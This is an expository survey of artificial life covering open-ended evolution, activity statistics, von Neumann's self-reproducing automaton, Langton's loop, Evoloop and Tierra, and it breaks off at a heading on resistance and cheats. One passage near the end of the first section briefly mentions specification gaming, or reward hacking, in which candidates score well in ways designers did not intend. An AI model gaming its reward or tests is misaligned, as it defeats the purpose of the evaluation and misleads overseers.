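# Artificial life by evolution or by design: open-ended evolution, the systems that tried it, and their safety

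## Artificial life, open-ended evolution and design: the terms and the tests

Artificial life is the study of lifelike systems that people make in software, hardware or biochemistry. Some of its researchers write programs that copy themselves inside a computer's memory, and others evolve the bodies of simulated animals or strip a bacterium down to the few genes it needs to live. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) gives the field's focus as "simulating and synthesizing systems that behave essentially like living systems". Opinions differ on how to make such a system. One approach is to build a simulated world, let the things in it reproduce with errors, and see what evolves. The other is to design the lifelike system piece by piece. The evolutionary approach is attractive because evolution has worked on Earth for about four billion years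 without anyone planning it. In computers, evolution has tended to produce new things for a while and then only more of the same.

Someone who simulates a flock of birds claims only that the program reproduces some feature of flocking, while someone who synthesizes life claims that the product is itself alive, whatever it consists of. Researchers in the field call the latter "life as it could be", which Channon, in *Passing the ALife test*, contrasts with models of life as we know it. A flocking model can be checked against how real birds turn, but a claim that a program is alive cannot be checked without first specifying what being alive requires.

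Thomas Ray, the ecologist who built Tierra, an early world of self-copying programs, proposed counting a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, find versions of this criterion in many papers but say the field has not widely accepted it. Self-replication is easy in software (computer viruses do it), so whether a program meets the criterion depends almost entirely on whether it is capable of open-ended evolution, and researchers have never agreed on what that is.

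### One generation of evolution

Natural selection occurs when the members of a population differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), and some of the differences affect how many offspring a member leaves (differential reproduction). These Darwinian conditions don't require cells or DNA. In biology, as Banzhaf and colleagues describe it, organisms reproduce, copying errors in the molecules below them supply variation, and the finite ecosystem around them selects among them. A programmer can supply all of this by other means. However, the conditions guarantee only natural selection. A population that has settled on the best design within reach still meets them, as long as mutants keep appearing and leaving fewer offspring.

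An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that repeatedly varies candidates, evaluates them and keeps some as parents. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox*, ran a very plain one on 200 strings of 20 bits each. Before such a run starts, the computer draws up a random table of values. Each bit contributes an amount to the string's fitness that depends on that bit and on the three bits after it, which makes 16 possible contributions per position. (Biologists call this an NK landscape, here with N = 20 and K = 3. Raising K makes the landscape more rugged, with more separate peaks.)

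In each generation, the program scores the strings from the table. It then draws two at random and takes the higher scorer as a parent. It copies the parent, flipping each bit with probability 0.05, so a child carries one flipped bit on average and about 36% of children are exact copies. It repeats the drawing and copying until it has 200 children, which form the next generation. The best string in the population turns up in about two of the 200 draws and wins them, so it leaves about two children. A mid-ranked string leaves about one, and the worst leaves almost none.

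The table of values is the fitness function, a score set by the experimenter that determines which candidates reproduce. The program copies and evaluates the strings, which do nothing themselves.

In Avida, the other system on which Dolson and colleagues tried their measurements, the organisms are small programs that contain the instructions for their own copying. Each new copy goes into another cell of a grid and overwrites whatever was there. A slow copier is likely to be overwritten before it finishes, so fast copiers become common, although nothing in the software scores programs for speed. This is implicit selection, in which whatever persists and copies itself becomes common. The literature has several names for the same contrast. Bedau and colleagues call a fitness function "endogenous" when it emerges from the environment and the other agents, while Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019),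 in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, call a score set in advance "extrinsic". Avida's users can easily reintroduce a score of that kind by adding "tasks", logic problems that earn a program extra processor time.

### What people write and what they leave open

Whether a whole system was evolved or designed is a poor question, because a person can design some parts and leave others to evolution. They may write only the physics of a world. They may also write the first organism, as in Avida, where a hand-coded ancestor copies itself inefficiently and does nothing else. They may write the score used to select organisms. At the far end of the range, a person writes the whole organism, as the mathematician John von Neumann did with his self-reproducing machine, and evolution has no part in making it.

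Even worlds that leave a lot to evolution contain a lot of design. Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* describes a world called Geb, which has no fitness score; all selection comes from the agents mating with and killing each other. But Channon designed the 20-by-20 grid they live on, the five actions open to them (reproduce, fight, turn left, turn right, move forward), the rules by which genes grow into a neural network, the limit of 20 neurons per agent, and a three-neuron starter network that gets the first agents reproducing.

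Banzhaf and colleagues say that software has an engineering model, which is what its author set out to make it do, and can also have a scientific model, which is what an observer finds it doing. If the aim is to learn whether simple rules can produce open-endedness, the engineering model must not include open-endedness. For example, someone who codes multicellular bodies into the rules and then observes them learns nothing about how such bodies arise.

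### What counts as open-ended

In *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report on a 2015 workshop in York, Taylor, Bedau and colleagues describe an open-ended system as one that keeps producing novel organisms and never settles into a state beyond which nothing fundamentally new occurs. They also report little agreement on a more precise definition. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports that there is still no full consensus.

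An example that Channon gave in York shows why endless novelty is not enough. If bit strings can grow and their environment favours longer ones, longer strings will keep evolving until the computer runs out of memory. Each is a new adaptation, but we would learn nothing from watching them. Requiring growing complexity as well would exclude bacteria, which have stayed fairly simple, and that would be odd because they have gone on evolving new abilities. Banzhaf and colleagues conclude that continual novelty is necessary for open-ended evolution but not sufficient, while continual growth in complexity is sufficient but not necessary. Channon also objected that including complexity in the definition would make it impossible to ask whether open-ended evolution causes complexity, since the answer would be yes by definition.

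Banzhaf and colleagues keep novelty and sort it into three kinds by how much it changes the observer's description of the system. Variation is a change that the description already allows for, such as a longer finch beak or a new allele. Innovation changes the description itself, as when a new species joins an ecosystem. Emergence is a larger change that requires a new kind of concept, such as the first appearance of sexual recombination or of multicellular organisms. On this view, a system is open-ended if it can continually produce innovation or emergence. Variation alone is not enough, since systems that are not open-ended, such as a car, also vary.

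This handles the growing strings only if the observer starts with a description that allows strings of any length. An observer who started with fixed-length strings would have to record every extra bit as an innovation. Banzhaf and colleagues accept this dependence on the starting description. They note that the extinction of a species counts as variation if the modeller keeps the species in the model with a population of zero, and as innovation if the modeller removes it.

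Packard and colleagues make no attempt at a single definition. The York workshop had concluded that there are several kinds of open-ended evolution, and a single system can show more than one of them. Packard and colleagues drew up a shorter list of kinds than York's while they were describing the work presented at a later workshop in Tokyo, and they called it the Tokyo categories. It covers the ongoing generation of:

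- interesting new kinds of entities and interactions;
- evolution of evolvability, where evolvability is the capacity of a lineage to produce useful heritable variation;
- major transitions;
- semantic evolution, meaning shifts in what the parts of a system signify, as when keywords in patents change their meaning over the years.

The categories overlap, and Packard and colleagues say that they expect better ones to replace them.

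Several researchers consider major transitions central to open-ended evolution. The term comes from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In a major transition, formerly independent reproducers become parts of a new, larger reproducing unit and can no longer reproduce on their own. The cells of an animal's body are the familiar example. The process can repeat, with the new wholes becoming parts of still larger wholes, but the number of basic units limits how many times. If ten units at each level form one unit at the next, a unit at level k uses up 10ᵏ basic units, so a world with a million basic units reaches its limit at level six, where it contains a single individual. David Ackley, another speaker in York, concluded that no finite system can be open-ended in this sense, since it must end with a population of one that lives forever. Banzhaf and colleagues respond by separating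 systems that are open-ended in theory from those that are "effectively" open-ended, which produce enough novelty for long enough. Life on Earth can only be open-ended in the second, weaker sense.

The word "interesting" in the Tokyo list is a harder problem, and Packard and colleagues admit that it is vague and subjective. They cite a simple model by Arend Hintze that endlessly produces new entities, which are all different but statistically very similar. They also give an example in which the word has a concrete meaning. In an analysis of patents, a new cluster of industries counts as interesting if a learning algorithm running alongside the data can detect it.

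Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, build a full definition on a similar idea. They are researchers at Google DeepMind with an interest in self-improving AI, and their definition does not require evolution at all. It requires a system that produces a sequence of artifacts (organisms, designs, game strategies) and an observer who tries to predict them. Write L(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable:

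- Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). If the observer stops learning, something harder to predict always lies further ahead.
- Learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T). Seeing more of the history always helps.

A television showing random static is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the static, and after that nothing gets any harder to predict. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the output is novel again but no longer learnable, because the old channels carry no information about the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A machine that designs aircraft may be open-ended for a student of engineering, while a mouse could learn nothing from the designs and a vastly superior alien would find nothing new in them. It also depends on how long the observer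 watches. AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, begins to plateau after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended with a horizon of a month.

The definition is precise, unlike "interesting", but it does not by itself exclude trivial cases. A machine that tosses a coin once a minute and prints the complete record of tosses so far is one example. An observer who has seen t tosses must guess the remaining T − t, so the error in bits is exactly T − t. This error grows with T and shrinks as t grows, so the machine meets both conditions. Hughes and colleagues say that an observer's interests enter through the choice of error measure, so they could reply that a person bored by coin tosses would choose a measure that ignores them. But the definition would then still depend on a subjective choice of error measure.

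### Counting what persists

Besides a definition, researchers need a way to tell whether evolution in a finished run was still making progress. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) describes this as arguably still the primary concern of the field. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard published a first method in 1992, and it grew into a set of measures called evolutionary activity statistics. These are based on the idea that useful innovations persist. The researcher picks a kind of component (genes, whole genotypes, species) and gives each component a counter that increases for as long as the component is present. The counters have no effect on the run.

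In the form that Channon gives, the statistics are:

- Presence: Δᵢ(t) = 1 if component i exists at time t, and 0 otherwise.
- Activity of a component: aᵢ(t) = Δᵢ(0) + Δᵢ(1) + … + Δᵢ(t) if component i exists at t, and 0 otherwise.
- Diversity: D(t) = the number of components with aᵢ(t) > 0.
- Total activity: Acum(t) = the sum of aᵢ(t) over all components.
- Mean activity: Ācum(t) = Acum(t) / D(t).
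- New activity: Anew(t) = (1 / D(t)) × the sum of aᵢ(t) over those components whose activity lies between a₀ and a₁.

Components in the band from a₀ to a₁ are still fairly young but have lasted too long for luck to be the likely reason.

Suppose a population carries three genes over four time steps. Gene P is present throughout. Gene Q is present at steps 1 and 2 and then dies out. Gene R arises by mutation at step 3 and survives to step 4. The band for new activity contains only the value 3.

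| Step | P | Q | R | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Total activity does not change at step 3, because the loss of Q's count offsets the increases in P's and R's. New activity rises from zero to 3 / 2 = 1.5 at that step, because P reaches the band. R has not reached it yet. If P and R both survive one more step, R will enter the band and new activity will again be 1.5.

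None of this shows that the genes are useful, since a useless gene can also survive by luck. Bedau and colleagues therefore run a "neutral shadow" beside the real population. Whenever a creature is born in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow creature reproduces, with the same mutation rate. Whenever a real creature dies, a randomly chosen shadow creature dies. The shadow's activity is what chance alone can produce, so the researcher subtracts it from the activity of the real run. Suppose that in the shadow of the little example, both founding genes vanish after step 2, and at step 4 there are two newer genes with counts of 2 and 1. The shadow's total is 3 and its mean is 1.5. The real run's adaptive total at step 4 is then 6 − 3 = 3, and its adaptive mean is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. If the difference is negligible or negative, the normalised activity is zero. The shadow also helps the researcher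 place the band. No shadow gene got past a count of 2, so 3 was a reasonable place for the band to start.

Bedau and colleagues use long-run trends to sort evolving systems into three classes, in which adaptive activity is absent, bounded or unbounded. The unbounded class requires that new activity stay positive while total activity grows without limit. Total activity is diversity times mean activity, so either factor can drive the growth. In 1998 they put the fossil record in the unbounded class and suspected that no artificial system belonged there. Others have since split and renumbered the classes, so a class number means little without its author. Bedau and colleagues put the biosphere in class 3, while Standish's *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* puts it in class 4 and includes a class for systems whose activity grows forever while nothing new appears.

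"Unbounded" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary mathematics. Bedau and colleagues call a quantity unbounded if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, tends to something above zero. The highest value must therefore grow at least in proportion to time. Diversity that rose as the square root of time would eventually pass any limit but still count as bounded.

### Where the statistics go wrong

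Gene P in the example shows a weakness of mean activity. If P stays in the population forever and diversity stays at two, the mean rises forever, whatever the other genes do. Channon proposed using the median instead, so that a few immortal components cannot make the measure rise indefinitely. Dolson and colleagues consider this a great improvement but point out that the median also fails once more than half of the components are immortal. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of evolving patterns in a simulated continuous medium, uses a variant in which a component gains activity only while its share of the population is rising, so periods of stasis add nothing.

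The shadow starts as a copy of the real population but drifts away from it. Channon observes that after long evolution the real components probably cluster together, so that a mutation of a good one often yields another good one, while the shadow's components are scattered. Because the two populations are then no longer comparable, he suggests resetting the shadow to match the real population at regular intervals.

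The most serious objection is that someone has to choose the components before counting can begin. Ackley argued in York that the statistics therefore miss major transitions, where the novelty is a new kind of component. Bedau and colleagues had anticipated this objection and called it the emergence problem. They argued that a big change at one level can also be detected at others. For example, a count of cell types would have shown a burst of activity when multicellular life began. This defence is plausible for a transition as large as multicellularity, but less convincing for a smaller one or for a component that keeps its form and takes on a new function. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* also raises this last case as an objection to the method.

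Dolson and colleagues respond to these difficulties by giving up the verdict. They treat open-endedness as a matter of degree and supply four measures, under the name MODES, to show whether a change to a system moves it in the right direction. In place of the shadow they use a persistence filter, which ignores any genome that has no living descendants after a set number of generations. They also strip each genome down to its informative sites, the positions where a substitution would alter fitness. On what remains they measure:

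- change: how many of the persistent genomes were absent at the previous check;
- novelty: how many have never appeared among the persistent genomes before;
- complexity: the largest number of informative sites in any one genome;
- ecology: the Shannon entropy of the population, which is high when many types coexist in similar numbers.

A population that cycles between two old designs scores on change but not on novelty, and this difference is hard to see in a plot of total activity. The filter is easier to add to most software than a shadow run, but it lets through some genomes that survived by luck. MODES has no measure for major transitions, though Dolson and colleagues say they would welcome one.

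### Questions to put to any artificial world

Statistics of this kind are little help in explaining how a particular world came to behave as it did. Plainer questions are more useful. What did people build by hand, including less obvious decisions such as Geb's limit of 20 neurons? What did evolution add that nobody had built in? At what point did novelty stop appearing, or was it still appearing when the experimenters ended the run?

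Where candidates are selected by an explicit score, the most common unintended behaviour is specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which a candidate scores well in a way its designer did not intend. Worlds with implicit selection have no test to game, but their agents can still behave in unintended ways. Channon gave Geb's agents the power to kill so that selection could come entirely from their own behaviour. In one of his twenty runs, a mutation appears to have spread through the only remaining species, and its members stopped reproducing and moving forward. They spent their time turning on the spot and trying to kill whatever was in front of them.

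## Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine and the loops that followed

John von Neumann's self-reproducing machine is the clearest case of replication by design. He worked out most of it on paper in the late 1940s and early 1950s to answer a question about evolution, decades before anyone could run it on a computer.

Von Neumann posed the question in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which make up the first part of his *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He began with two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. Living things descend from much simpler ancestors, so organisms must be able to produce something more complicated than themselves. Machines, however, seem to become less complicated with each generation. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another machine must contain a complete description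 of it as well as rules for assembling it.

Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how involved an object's operations are, not how intricate its structure is, and he admitted that the idea was vague. He concluded that machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts can build only simpler machines, while those above the minimum can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions, assuming simple parts of one or two dozen kinds, but said he had no good estimate.

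### Building from a description

Von Neumann first imagined the machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts, which it picks up and joins together. In 1948 he described eight kinds of part: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, a muscle, a welder and a cutter. He thought choosing the parts was a matter of common sense. If they already behaved like whole organisms, there would be nothing left to explain, and if they were the size of atoms, the details of physics would obscure the problem.

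Von Neumann thought it easier for such a machine to reproduce from a description of itself than by examining itself and copying what it finds. *Who Needs Genomes?*, by McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp, gives his two reasons. A working machine may change during the inspection, so the copy may not match the original. It is also effectively impossible to inspect the inside of a three-dimensional object without taking it apart. A description made from a chain of inert parts avoids both problems, because it doesn't change and every link is exposed.

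The machine therefore carries a chain that lists, in binary code, the steps for building some machine X. Von Neumann wrote this chain as φ(X). Three units work on it:

- A, the constructor, follows φ(X) step by step and builds X, using up the chain as it goes.
- B, the copier, turns one φ(X) into two without interpreting it.
- C, the controller, runs B, then runs A on one of the two chains, then ties the finished X to the other chain and releases them.

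None of these units can reproduce itself. But X can be any machine the constructor is able to build, including A + B + C. In that case B makes two copies of φ(A + B + C), A uses up one of them to build a new A + B + C, and C attaches the remaining copy to the new machine:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) and (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The offspring is complete, but the parent is left without a description, so it cannot reproduce again. Arthur Burks, who edited the book after von Neumann's death, pointed out that if B makes three copies instead of two, both parent and offspring are complete.

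Von Neumann answered the objection that this is circular by pointing out that he had defined A, B and C to work for any X, and only afterwards chose an X that contains them. The machine also avoids an infinite regress by using the description twice, once as instructions and once as data. If the constructor had to build the new chain from instructions, the chain would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of that description, and so on. The copier avoids this by duplicating the chain without interpreting it. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, copying it and following it to make proteins. Von Neumann had his scheme by 1948, five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA.

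### Which changes the offspring inherit

A machine that only made copies of itself would be of little use, so von Neumann added a fourth unit, D, which can be any machinery. If the chain describes A + B + C + D, the offspring has a D too. He then asked what happens when one element changes at random.

| Where the change falls | Usual result |
|---|---|
| In A, B or C itself | The machine fails to make a complete copy |
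| In the description of A, B or C | The machine builds a changed offspring, which is sterile |
| In the description of D | The offspring has a changed unit, D′, and passes it on |

Damage to D itself, as opposed to its description, would not reach the offspring, because the constructor works only from the chain.

The third row of the table shows how complexity can grow. D′ may be more complicated than D, and the copier duplicates its description just as it did the old one. Taylor reports in *Creativity in Evolution* that von Neumann regarded the copier as the decisive step for this reason. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who drew the parallel with biology that a lineage can become more complex by extending its genetic instructions without redesigning its basic biochemistry.

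McMullin and colleagues dispute the second row. They accept that a changed constructor usually makes the offspring sterile, but think the offspring may sometimes still reproduce and decode its chain differently. This would matter because the decoding determines which new machines a single mutation can produce. They tested the idea in Ray's Tierra. Programs there normally copy themselves directly, so the team wrote an ancestor with a coded genome that included a description of the lookup table used to decode it. Some descendants had altered tables and still bred true. When the team transplanted one such descendant's genome into the original ancestor, the genome did not recreate the descendant, which confirmed that the code itself had changed. They call the result very preliminary and do not expect such simple recodings to make much difference to what can evolve.

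### Copying machines or growing complexity

McMullin argues in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* that von Neumann's real problem was how machines can build machines more complex than themselves, with no limit to the growth in complexity. People often take von Neumann's machine as an answer to the question of how a machine can copy itself, which McMullin calls "Burks' problem". The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* contain much the same interpretation as McMullin's.

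Copying alone can be done much more simply. Burks gave the example of a grid in which a cell switches on whenever one of its neighbours is on, so that every "on" cell reproduces. To rule this out, he required a self-reproducing machine to be a universal computer as well, meaning that it can carry out any computation. In 1973 Herman got round this requirement by designing cells that spread like a crystal and also contain the working part of a universal computer. Von Neumann instead excluded growing crystals by requiring that a self-reproducer be able to undergo heritable mutations.

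For McMullin, a solution to the real problem is a whole class of machines, from simple to complex, in which each can reproduce itself and mutations lead from one to another. Von Neumann's design supplies such a class, since the same A, B and C can carry any D. But a population may not evolve from simple machines to complex ones, because the design does not ensure that machines with a more complex D leave more offspring.

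The 1949 lectures support McMullin's reading because they start from the puzzle about complication and arrive at self-reproduction while trying to solve it. The manuscript von Neumann began in 1952 supports it less clearly, since it lists self-reproduction fourth of five questions and evolution last. Von Neumann promised definite answers on construction and self-reproduction, but said the question about evolution first needed to be stated more clearly, particularly what "efficiency" means. Burks concentrated on completing this manuscript, so his emphasis on copying is understandable.

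### Twenty-nine states and 200,000 cells

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested replacing the floating parts with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule, because it would be easier to analyse. Von Neumann chose an infinite grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its four neighbours, so the rule has to cover 29⁵, or about 20.5 million, combinations. A machine is a pattern of cell states, and it builds another machine by changing the states of cells elsewhere on the grid.

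Von Neumann seems to have stopped work on the manuscript in 1953 and died in 1957 without finishing the design. In the 1966 edition, Burks showed how to complete it. *From Idea to Reality* repeats a 1955 estimate that a single machine with its description takes up roughly 200,000 cells, and that simulating the birth of one offspring takes at least twice as many. No computer of the time could run that simulation. Umberto Pesavento published the first working implementation in 1995, using a slightly modified and simplified design.

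The machine copies itself perfectly as long as nothing disturbs it. It cannot repair itself, so outside damage can easily stop it. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024) point out in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* that it also has no source of variation. Its description can carry mutations, but nothing in its world causes any.

Yinusa and Nehaniv (2011), in *Study of inheritable mutations in von Neumann self-reproducing automata*, therefore made the mutations themselves. They altered the description of such a machine in Golly, a program for running cellular automata, and followed its descendants. Some changes left the machine unable to finish reproducing or gave it offspring that could not live. Others were neutral and inherited, and some produced a more complex lineage. This confirms von Neumann's argument that complexity can be inherited and can grow, but it does not show that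 evolution would make it grow, since the researchers chose the mutations and the machines did not compete.

### Langton's loop

In 1984 Christopher Langton, who later founded artificial life as a research field, published a self-replicator more than 2,000 times smaller than von Neumann's machine. *Towards a Framework for Observing Artificial Evolutionary Systems* (2009) gives the size of Langton's replicator as 86 cells, in a world where each cell has eight possible states and the same neighbourhood as in von Neumann's.

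The loop is a square ring of core cells with sheath cells on both sides and an arm sticking out. The signals that circulate in the core describe the loop. At the junction with the arm, each signal splits in two. One copy continues round the loop, and the other travels to the tip of the arm, where it makes the arm grow or turn left. The description is therefore both copied and executed, as in von Neumann's machine. Because all four sides are alike, the signals only need to describe one side and one corner. The arm executes them four times and closes on itself to form a new loop.

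Langton made his loop small by giving up the universal constructor. Von Neumann's machine can build a huge range of other machines from their descriptions, while Langton's can build only a loop like itself. The update rule handles much of the construction, fixing how arms grow, turn and close. The loop also has nothing like D, and it cannot vary in ways that are both viable and heritable.

Langton thought Burks's demand for a universal computer was too strong. He proposed instead that reproduction is non-trivial if the system both copies its instructions without interpreting them and executes them to make the offspring. His loop passes this test but fails von Neumann's, because it cannot inherit mutations. McMullin calls the loop clearly trivial, though with a question mark, and uses it as a counterexample to Langton's criterion. Sayama and Nehaniv describe it as the first non-trivial self-replicator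 to be run, but they are doubtful about its successors. Some researchers removed the sheath from one side, then the whole sheath, until the replicators were hard to tell apart from the trivial cases Langton had wanted to exclude. Others added computing power to the loops, but the loops did not need it to reproduce.

Sayama and Nehaniv describe rules that replicate any finite pattern on the grid. If each cell's new state is the sum of its neighbours' states modulo a prime number, the pattern turns into multiple copies of itself, and the rule alone causes the copying. Langton's loop falls somewhere between that case and von Neumann's machine, because its replication depends largely on the rule but also on the loop's signals.

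### Sayama's Evoloop

Langton hoped that colonies of loops would evolve if someone introduced variation into their descriptions. But his rule covered only the situations that arise when a loop reproduces undisturbed. Loops that had stopped reproducing also stayed in place and filled up the space.

Hiroki Sayama dealt with the clogging first, by adding a "dissolving" state that appears whenever cells meet in a combination the rule does not otherwise cover. It spreads through all connected active cells and erases them. A loop that breaks down now disappears and leaves room for others, so generations can replace one another.

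Sayama then revised the rest of the rule so that it would work in many more local situations. Loops that collide no longer always break down. Some can still reproduce with altered signals, which their offspring inherit. Sayama published the result in 1999 as Evoloop, with nine states per cell. Collisions supply the variation without any random mutation, so the same starting pattern always produces the same evolutionary history. Evoloop also has no fitness function, and nothing in the software represents an individual or selection. Sayama and Nehaniv call it the first case of self-reproducers in von Neumann's sense evolving by natural selection. With a slightly altered rule, loops appeared from a starting pattern that contained none.

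The loops evolved to be small. A small loop has fewer cells to build, so it finishes a copy sooner. Suppose a small loop needs 100 updates per copy and a larger one needs 150. Starting from one of each, with plenty of room, there would be eight small loops and four large ones after 300 updates. In a crowded world, a small loop also needs less free space for its offspring. A larger loop has no advantage to offset this, because its extra cells do no useful work. Loops have no counterpart to von Neumann's D, which could in principle make up for the extra copying time by helping the machine survive.

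Each successful lineage of Sayama's loops was simpler than its ancestors, which looks like the reverse of what von Neumann wanted. Sayama did not set out to breed small loops, and his rule contains no preference for them. Salzberg and Sayama later recorded the genome of every loop that appeared in their runs and found much more diversity than they had expected. The loops kept evolving long after they had reached the minimum size, so size was a poor measure of when evolution had stopped, although new arrangements of signals in a minimal loop are a modest kind of novelty.

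Other researchers changed the rules again so that loops could protect themselves in collisions, which, according to Sayama and Nehaniv, helped to maintain more species. In another version, loops exchange genetic information when they collide. A 2009 version made this ability heritable, so evolution could maintain it. Even so, Sayama and Nehaniv judge that nearly all evolving systems of this kind, including newer ones with continuous states such as some descendants of Lenia, end up with one or a few dominant species. Changing the environment during the run may delay this, but perhaps not indefinitely.

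### The same limit in 1953

Nils Aall Barricelli reached a similar limit long before the loops. *From Idea to Reality* credits him with the first experiments in artificial evolution on a computer. He started with graph paper, then in 1953 worked night shifts on the computer of von Neumann's group in Princeton. In his first world, a row of squares holds whole numbers, and a number n copies itself n squares to the right, or to the left if it is negative. When two numbers copy themselves into the same square, a different number appears there, so collisions cause the mutations, as they do in Evoloop. The numbers reproduced, varied and adapted, but Barricelli complained that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

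Barricelli made cooperation necessary by changing the rule so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby. Groups of numbers then evolved that could reproduce only together. On the computer, one dominant kind of group succeeded another over thousands of generations, and some groups were parasites.

Von Neumann's machine would be a better test of whether complexity can grow by evolution, because the added complexity could go into its D. Nobody has run that test. Sayama and Nehaniv list the missing steps as open problems: a version that tolerates collisions and noise, as Evoloop does, and then Darwinian evolution in a population of such machines. Each machine takes up 200,000 cells, so a population of a thousand would occupy 200 million cells before any reproduced.

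## Tierra and Avida: hand-written programs left to evolve

A whole population in Tierra takes up less room than one of von Neumann's machines. Thomas Ray wrote an ancestor program of 80 instructions and set aside enough memory for about 60,000 instructions to hold it and all its living descendants. He could therefore start a lineage in January 1990, let copying errors accumulate and watch what evolved. Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began work on Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. They took the idea from Tierra and added rewards for programs that perform logic operations.

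### A machine code that tolerates errors

Ray came to programming after years of research in tropical rain forests. In *How I created life in a virtual universe* (1993), he recalls that most members of the artificial life group at Los Alamos were sceptical of his plan when he visited in October 1989. They told him that machine code, the language a processor executes directly, is "brittle", meaning that almost any random change to a working program breaks it. Ray accepted that this was probably true of existing machine codes, but he blamed their design. Most mutations harm living things too, and life still evolves. He designed and wrote a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, and gave it a more forgiving machine code.

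In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) describes giving Tierra a very small instruction set, one of two features he borrowed from molecular biology. An ordinary machine instruction usually includes a number, such as a memory address, and each different number makes it in effect a different instruction. Redcode, the language of the programming game Core Wars, has versions with only ten nominal instructions, but Ray counts about 10¹¹ once he includes the numbers. Tierra has 32 instructions with no numbers attached, so five bits are enough to write any of them, and every five-bit pattern is a valid instruction. A program has to build any number it needs. To get 4, for example, it can set the lowest bit of an empty register to make 1, then shift left twice.

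The other feature is addressing by template. An ordinary jump instruction gives an exact address, so inserting a single instruction can make every later address wrong. A Tierran jump is followed by a short pattern made from two kinds of do-nothing instruction, which can be written as 0 and 1. If the pattern is 0001, the virtual machine searches in both directions for the nearest 1110, its complement, and continues from the end of it. If the machine finds no match within a set distance, it ignores the jump and records an error. Ray compares this to two proteins that meet in a cell because their surfaces fit, without either one specifying where the other is.

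### Processor time, memory and death

Each program in Tierra has its own simulated processor, and a circular queue called the slicer gives every processor a short turn. Ray could choose how the length of a turn depended on program length. If all turns are equal, small programs have an advantage, because a program of 40 instructions needs roughly half as many turns to copy itself as one of 80. If turns are proportional to program length, size alone gives no advantage.

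A program can write only to its own block of memory and to a second block it has reserved for its offspring, but it can read and execute any other program's code. Ray compares this protection to a semi-permeable cell membrane.

When the memory is about 80% full, a second queue, the reaper, begins removing programs. It kills the program at the top, and newborn programs join at the bottom. A program moves up a place when it makes an error, unless the program ahead of it has made more. It can move down by successfully executing either of two instructions that are hard to execute without error. Programs therefore generally die in order of age, oldest first, but badly flawed ones die sooner.

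Variation comes from three kinds of error. The system flips random bits anywhere in memory, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed. It also flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so one in every 12 to 31 copies of the ancestor contains a copying error. Finally, instructions occasionally give slightly wrong results, such as adding two when they should add one.

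Ray wrote no fitness function, but the rules he set still affect what evolves. He decided whether short programs would have an advantage, and he let programs run each other's code.

### From the ancestor to the parasite

Ray wrote the ancestor to help him debug the simulator and gave it no abilities beyond copying itself. It works as follows:

1. It searches for the template 1111, which marks its beginning, and the template 1110, which marks its end.
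2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length, 80, and reserves a block of that length.
3. It calls its copy procedure, which begins with the template 1100. The procedure copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the offspring a processor of its own. It then reserves another block and starts again.

The program executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one. After the system has executed about 400,000 instructions, memory holds about 375 programs and the reaper starts running.

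Parasites usually appear within the first few million instructions. Ray gives an example in which a single flipped bit produces one. Instruction 42 of the ancestor is the third symbol of the template 1100. If it changes from 0 to 1, the template becomes 1110, which marks the end of a program. When the mutant measures itself, it stops there and gets a length of 45, so it copies only its first 45 instructions into its offspring.

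This offspring has no copy procedure and cannot reproduce alone. But it still contains the call to one, and the search for the matching template can extend 200 to 400 instructions in either direction, well into its neighbours' memory. If a normal program is within range, the parasite's processor runs that program's copy procedure, which copies the parasite. The host loses nothing directly, but it now has to compete with a program that has little more than half as much to copy.

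Parasites need enough hosts nearby. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' calls fail, the failures count as errors, and the reaper removes the parasites. The hosts then recover and the cycle starts again. Ray notes that the two populations rise and fall as predators and prey do in the standard equations of ecology.

### Resistance, hyperparasites and cheats

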